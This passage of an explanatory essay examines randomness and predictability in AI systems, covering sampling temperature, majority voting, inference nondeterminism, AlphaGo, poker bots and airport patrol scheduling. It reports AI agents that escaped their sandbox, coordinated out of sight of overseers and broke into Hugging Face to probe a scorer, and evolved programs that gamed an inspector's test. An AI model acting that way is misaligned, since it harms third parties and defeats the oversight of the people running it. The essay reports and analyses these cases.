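Wu and colleagues also found that average accuracy stayed nearly the same from temperature 0 to 1.2. They then counted a question as solved if any answer was right. With 1,024 answers at each of twelve temperatures, four small models solved an average of 7.3 percentage points more questions than with 1,024 answers at a temperature of 0.6. They conclude that some hard questions are solvable only at certain temperatures.

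Their example is weak evidence. A model solved one problem twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9, but even if its chance of success were the same at both temperatures, it would fail every time at 0.9 in about 14% of such experiments. Their better evidence comes from giving one model 13,312 attempts per problem at a single temperature. It validly solved no more problems than it had in 1,024 attempts, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) nonetheless finds that even the best possible mixture of temperatures usually adds only a little over a single temperature suited to the number of attempts.

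### Many answers and a vote

Drawing many answers helps only if there is some way to choose among them. The simplest way is to take the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early test in which taking the most common of 40 answers raised a Google model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 56.5% to 74.4%.

A vote among a model's answers can pick the right one even if most of them are wrong. If 30% are right and the rest are scattered over many different numbers, the right answer wins. If 40% instead give the same wrong number, the right answer nearly always loses once there are enough votes.

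Voting therefore exaggerates whatever tendency the model already has. If a model is right 60% of the time on one two-choice question and 40% of the time on another, a vote over five answers is right 68% and 32% of the time, and a vote over 101 answers about 98% and 2%. Average accuracy stays at 50%. The system also becomes much easier to predict, because a vote over many random draws almost always returns the model's most likely answer.

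This explains an odd result in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026). Two small models answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting raised their overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. When a model usually gets a question wrong, a single answer is still sometimes right by luck, and voting makes that less likely. Voting lowered the chance of being right by 47 percentage points on one question and raised it by 70 on another.

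Voting was still the right choice here for anyone who only wanted the highest total score. Voting only on the questions where it helps would be better, but Bahuguna found no easy way to identify them. When the weaker model's answers agreed most, the majority was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than when they agreed least.

A single answer at temperature zero is harder for voting to beat than a randomly drawn one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and Wojtczak, 2026) compared voting over five answers with a single temperature-zero answer on small models. Voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the questions. In most cases it corrected more errors than it introduced, but one model scored three points lower with voting on one mathematics test.

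Models that reason at length before answering do much better overall, but voting has limits for them too. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three such models 150 problems from mathematics competitions. The majority of 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing from them would have been right only 87.7% of the time overall.

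Ma and Zhang then made eight further attempts at each problem and changed the answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. The answer almost never changed when the same model reasoned again. When the model instead wrote programs to calculate the answer, and at least six of the eight agreed, the change corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Asking a more accurate model helped the weaker ones, but the researchers could not show that any combination of two models beat the better one alone.

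Sampling more answers from a model and taking the most common one can't remove an error that most of the answers share. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the general point that this kind of voting works when attempts go wrong in different ways. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning makes a model's errors fall more often on the same wrong answer, though it doesn't establish that this makes voting less useful. In 280 combinations of method, test and model, no scheme that gave more weight to confident answers reliably beat a plain vote. Errors that all point the same way make a model easier to predict, as they did with the students who answered differently when the question mentioned deaths.

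### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text even when the temperature is set to zero, though that setting removes the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding.

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. But if it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A language model does a huge number of such additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from a different preceding text.

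Differences between repeated runs of a typical language model come from the way servers group requests. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the arithmetic add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Many engineers instead blame the graphics chips, whose parallel parts may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines found that this does not cause the differences in a typical language model. Repeating one large calculation a thousand times on such a chip gave exactly the same digits every time.

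In their test, the engineers gave a large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

The problem can be fixed by making the order of addition the same for every batch size. When the programs were rewritten this way, all thousand texts were identical. The rewritten programs are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to handle a thousand requests without the fix and 42 seconds with the improved version of it.

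Whether the unrepaired server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. It produces the same results when given exactly the same requests from all users, but a single user, who can't see the other requests, may get different answers to the same question. An engineer who wanted to predict a model by running a copy would have to reproduce the other users' requests as well, or use the repaired programs. This unpredictability is a side effect of saving time, and engineers can remove it if they accept slower processing.

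### How alike the answers are

Random draws don't guarantee variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real user questions with no single right answer, such as requests for slogans or stories. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 language models and drew 50 answers per question from each model at a temperature of 1.

The researchers compared the answers using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and question. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto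 for a page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues worry that people who keep reading such similar text will come to think alike. They report that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated questions are a poor standard of comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and often a style. Using answers that Jiang's group had collected, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the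 pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original research exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained, but less than the first comparison suggested.

The second group of metaphors also seems to have been smaller than it looked. The answers contained many metaphors, but only the river was common. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models, some with several metaphors, and found a river in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers that Jiang's group had shared with them, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

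Someone guessing a model's next metaphor for time could therefore say "a river" and be right about four times in five, despite the random draw. Time is an easy subject to guess because its answers varied less than those for most of the twelve subjects Schaeffer's group tried. The result does not show that models are more predictable than people, since rivers have stood for time since Heraclitus and neither research group has a set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three questions but suspected that most of their participants had used a language model.

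Changing the prompt can make the answers more varied. The most effective wording told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. Across twelve subjects, the strongest wordings reduced the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But answers too vague to classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise by enough to rule out chance.

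### Random picks and gambles

When a user asks a model to pick a number at random, the draw is random, but the probabilities come from training and need not be equal. If the model gives 7 a probability of 50% among the numbers from one to ten, an observer who guesses 7 will be right half the time. At temperature zero, the model would pick 7 every time, unless rounding differences changed the result. A higher temperature makes the numbers' probabilities more even, but it also makes every irrelevant token more likely.

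Researchers documented such preferences in models that have since been replaced. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues reported that a version of Llama 2 chose five far too often when asked for a number from one to ten. Another model, asked for a random first name, chose Avery 40 times as often as the name occurs in the United States. The same year, Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg asked models to invent series of coin tosses. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly all the human biases the researchers tested for, often more strongly than people do, while the older GPT-3.5 was closer to random. The models may resemble people because they learned from human text. A developer can avoid the problem by letting the model call an ordinary random number generator.

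Older studies give mixed evidence on whether language models choose between gambles as people do. In 2023 Marcel Binz, who later led the work on Centaur, and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 some of the problems that psychologists use to study risk. It made reasonable choices and showed some, but not all, of the human biases. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several models to predict people's choices, or to choose as a person would, using the large collection of gambles that Peterson's group had worked with. The models' answers followed expected value more closely than people's choices do.

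Neither result necessarily holds for current models, since further training can change such tendencies, as Centaur shows. How closely a model's choices follow expected value depends on its training and prompt, and being a program does not in itself make a model biased like a human or strictly calculating.

### A fly in the program

In *FlyAI*, Matthies, Schlonsak and colleagues (2024) tried to make a program less predictable by connecting it to a living fly. They start from the view that a conventional AI always gives the same output for the same input and lacks the erratic quality of human decisions. The thousand answers about Feynman show that this is often untrue of language models, but it fits the program they started with, which plays Gobang, a board game won by the first player to get five pieces in a row.

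The researchers kept the fly in a transparent box with a camera and fans. A fan blew briefly to make the fly move, image-recognition software located it, and a formula turned the direction and length of its flight into a whole number from 0 to 49. The game program works by search, like a classic chess program. The researchers used random numbers to alter its play in two ways. One changed how many moves ahead the program searched, from one to three. The other sometimes made it choose a move with a lower score.

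Each altered program played 500 games against the original, and eleven people played it ten times each:

| Player | What varied | Source of the numbers | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | How far it looked ahead | Python's generator | 61% |
| Agent B | Which move it took | Python's generator | 59% |
| Agent C | Both | Python's generator | 34% |
| Agent Fly | Both | The fly | 68% |
| People | – | – | 39% |

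Python is a programming language whose built-in generator produces pseudorandom numbers. The researchers conclude that the fly made the program less predictable and more successful.

The difference between 68% and 34% is far too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that a living source is better than an artificial one, because the fly's numbers were also much less evenly spread. Matthies and colleagues drew 1,050 numbers from each source, so each of the 50 possible numbers came up 21 times on average. The statistics they give for the fly make sense only as counts of how often each number came up. Read that way, they show that half of the 50 numbers came up four times or fewer, while some came up very often. With Python's generator, most numbers came up between about 17 and 25 times.

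This matters because the numbers controlled how well the program played. If most of the fly's numbers produced the same setting, Agent Fly would have played a fairly steady game with occasional departures, while Agent C kept switching between careful and careless play. To test whether the fly itself contributed anything, the researchers would have needed a fifth program that used pseudorandom numbers with the same uneven frequencies. If that program also won 68% of its games, the uneven frequencies would be enough to explain the result without the fly.

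Their own data suggest that the unevenness came from the formula. When they fed the fly's movements through a hash function, a fixed rule that thoroughly scrambles its input, the resulting numbers were about as evenly spread as Python's. They don't report any games played with these numbers.

The experiment also measured wins and didn't test whether the program's moves could be predicted. A program that looks ahead in this way assumes that its opponent will make the strongest reply and doesn't study the opponent's habits, so Agent Fly can't have won by being hard to predict, as a player of matching pennies is when tossing a coin. By the ordinary measure, the fly's raw numbers were easier to predict than Python's, because an observer who always guessed the most common number would be right more often.

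A fly's one advantage over a pseudorandom generator is that it has no seed for an opponent to steal. A circuit that measures electrical noise has no seed either, and it works much faster. The fly sometimes rested and ignored the fan, or hid where the camera couldn't see it.

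## Surprising and deliberately random behaviour in systems put to use

The fly was part of an experiment, but systems in practical use have also behaved in ways nobody foresaw. Some were built to score highly and did so by a method their makers had not thought of. Others make random choices by design.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records that several of its moves in the second game surprised the expert commentators. The most famous was move 37. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its makers, didn't know what to make of it at first. He writes on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced player would have played it, and that AlphaGo had calculated only a one in ten thousand chance that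 a player would choose it.

AlphaGo played it anyway because that figure estimates what people do, and AlphaGo was trying to win. As Google DeepMind explains, one neural network, the policy network, proposes moves, and another, the value network, predicts the winner. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a game, a search combines the two networks. In the version that DeepMind described in *Nature* shortly before the match, the search repeatedly picks a move, looks ahead from it, and records a result between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). It picks whichever move has the highest value of:

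average result so far + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is how many times the search has examined that move, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for likely moves that the search has rarely examined.

Suppose that c is 5 and all the usual moves have an average result of 0. After 10,000 look-aheads, the search has examined a usual move with a probability of 0.4 about 4,000 times, so that move's bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 100 ÷ 4,001, or 0.05. An unexamined move with a probability of 0.0001 also has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100, or 0.05, so the search is about to try it. If its results then average 0.1, it stays ahead of the others, and after about 4,000 more look-aheads the search has examined it more than any other move. AlphaGo plays the move it has examined most. A low probability therefore delays a move's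 first examination but can't rule the move out. *Move 37*, an online demonstration, describes the real move as a case in which the search overrode the policy network.

Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" based on probability calculation, but that this move changed his mind. He was right that AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but "merely" was inaccurate, because that calculation produced the move that impressed him.

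AlphaGo's code did not make Move 37 inevitable. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that another copy, trained on the same human games, might never have explored such moves when it played against itself, and so might never have learned their value. During the match, AlphaGo also evaluated positions partly by playing quick games to the end with randomly drawn moves.

In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, the most famous human move of the match. AlphaGo's policy network gave it odds of about one in ten thousand, which made it about as surprising, by that measure, as the most famous machine move. AlphaGo played badly afterwards and lost the game, its only defeat of the match. One guess at the time was that its search had never examined the start of Lee's sequence.

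### Programs that passed the test

In digital evolution, researchers make altered copies of programs, keep those that do best on some measure, and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, collects first-hand accounts of the surprises that resulted.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, had to fix a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

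Another example comes from Charles Ofria, who studied programs that copy themselves and wanted to stop them from evolving to do so faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying in response to those inputs, so they looked dead during the test but copied quickly elsewhere.

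Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment, but speeds still rose. The programs now varied at random whether they did the tasks that speeded up their copying. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster than its parent. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that began to outpace its ancestors. Random choice had evolved as a defence against an inspector, much as Anna uses a coin against Ben.

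Fish could fairly blame the empty list on a fault in the tests. Ofria's programs are harder to dismiss this way, because after he fixed the fault he had found, they evolved a way around the fix.

These accounts show that programs can surprise the people who wrote the rules. They can't show how often this happens, because researchers chose them for being surprising and had no reason to submit runs that went as planned.

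### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, which can act as well as write. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

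OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents "began unexpectedly communicating" and that their actions were unintended. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day, 26 August. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and warn that these readers made errors.

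The reason for the attack was also unexpected. Cotra wrote afterwards that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal answers, but they had already found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. They had read a paper about the test, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

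This is relevant to the argument's third step. Someone who knew OpenAI's scoring rule and assumed the agents would do whatever scored best would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. To predict what the agents did, she would have needed to know what they had wrongly concluded about the rule.

Some agents declined to take part, and one wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack soon joined in, so an observer who understood the situation could have predicted most of their choices.

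There had been warning signs. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. In late May, one of its teams had noticed messages between agents and unauthorised internet access. In tests after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software used in its customers' version, and their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These results support the view that engineers can learn what a program will do by running it first, although OpenAI already knew what to look for when it obtained them.

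The scoring may have encouraged the behaviour. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises an article in *Fortune*, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. An agent that couldn't solve its task therefore couldn't lower its score by cheating.

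### What later inquiries found

In September a researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, traced related activity back to 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported his finding that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face. Researchers who reviewed his evidence saw no sign that this earlier attempt had succeeded. OpenAI at first treated the July break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models that resorted to unwanted strategies on hard tasks. The company still considers it the most severe case it has found.

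California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". Both claims can be true, because a developer can foresee that a model may cause harm without knowing exactly what it will do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

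IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an episode that occurred on 20 September even though OpenAI had already strengthened its security. According to the complaint, an agent escaped its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made 27 of these cases public. No court has tested these allegations, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Even with an exact count, calculating a rate would require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, and OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in this one evaluation. To find out whether people surprise us more than agents do, researchers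 would have to give both the same tasks and have the same observers forecast what each would do, which the investigations of the break-in were not designed to do.

### Poker programs that draw their actions

The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus are unpredictable by design. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built both to play no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have. A player who bets only with strong hands reveals them by betting, so a good player sometimes bluffs and must keep opponents from telling when.

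The programs learn how often to take each action by playing an enormous number of practice hands against themselves. For each situation they keep a running total, called regret, of how much more they would have won by taking a given action than by playing as they did. They then choose among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to it:

| Action | Regret so far | Probability next time |
|---|---|---|
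| Fold | −20 | 0% |
| Call | 30 | 75% |
| Raise | 10 | 25% |

If raising turns out well in the next few practice hands, the regret for not raising grows and the program raises more often. In a two-player game, the program's average probabilities of choosing each action approach a plan that no opponent can beat in the long run. Poker has far too many situations to practise them all, so Libratus first works out a plan for a simplified version of the game. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, describes how Libratus then fills in the details during play and how a further procedure repairs weaknesses that its opponents have found.

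In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 one-on-one hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that Libratus won $1,766,250 in chips. That is 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, where the big blind is a compulsory opening bet of $100. Brown told Communications of the ACM that the result was statistically significant at the 99.98% level, which makes luck a very unlikely explanation.

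Pluribus plays at tables of six, where the guarantee for two players no longer applies, so the case for its method rests on its results. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm reported two tests:

| Test of Pluribus | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy against five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Five copies against one professional | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

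Two professionals took turns in the second test, playing 5,000 hands each. The evidence is weaker than for Libratus. In the first test, the usual 95% range runs from −0.1 to 9.7, so it just includes no advantage. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents, and on that test a result this good would occur by luck about 3% of the time. They had already used a statistical method to remove much of the luck of the cards.

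These wins show that a program can choose at random and still play better than the best human players, but the programs also calculated very well, so we can't tell from the wins how much the randomness contributed. Claudico, an earlier program from the same group, also randomized its actions, and professionals beat it in 2015.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

From August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used ARMOR, a program developed by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to decide when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. An attacker can watch the police for weeks before acting, and people who write schedules by hand tend to fall into patterns.

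ARMOR assumes that the attacker knows how likely the police are to be in each place but not where they will be on a given day. Suppose there is one dog team and two terminals. An attack on an unguarded terminal is worth 3 to the attacker at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. If the team is at A with probability p, the attacker can expect 3(1 − p) at A and p at B. The police want to make the larger of these as small as possible:

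| Schedule | Attacker's best target | Expected value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | B | 1 |
| Even split | A | 1.5 |
| At A three days in four | Either | 0.75 |

An even split is worse than always guarding A, so randomness helps only with the right probabilities. The real program handled more places and several possible kinds of attacker, each with its own values. It calculated the best probabilities and then drew a schedule from them. Officers could also set their own requirements, such as a checkpoint at a particular time.

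There is little evidence about whether the patrols made the airport safer. The police kept ARMOR after a six-month trial, so they evidently found it useful. In the developers' simulations, its schedules did better than schedules that gave every option an equal chance. But the simulations estimated what attackers want in the same way ARMOR did, so they couldn't test whether those estimates were right. Tambe has also cited guns that officers found at the checkpoints, though officers might have found as many with a handmade schedule.

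In 2010 Matthew Taylor, Tambe and two colleagues examined how to evaluate such a system and concluded that computer scientists' usual tests, such as proofs that a schedule is optimal, may be largely irrelevant. A lack of attacks is also weak evidence that a schedule works, because attacks on airports are so rare that several years without one would be likely under almost any schedule. Deterrence is hard to count too, since an attacker who watches the patrols and gives up leaves no record.
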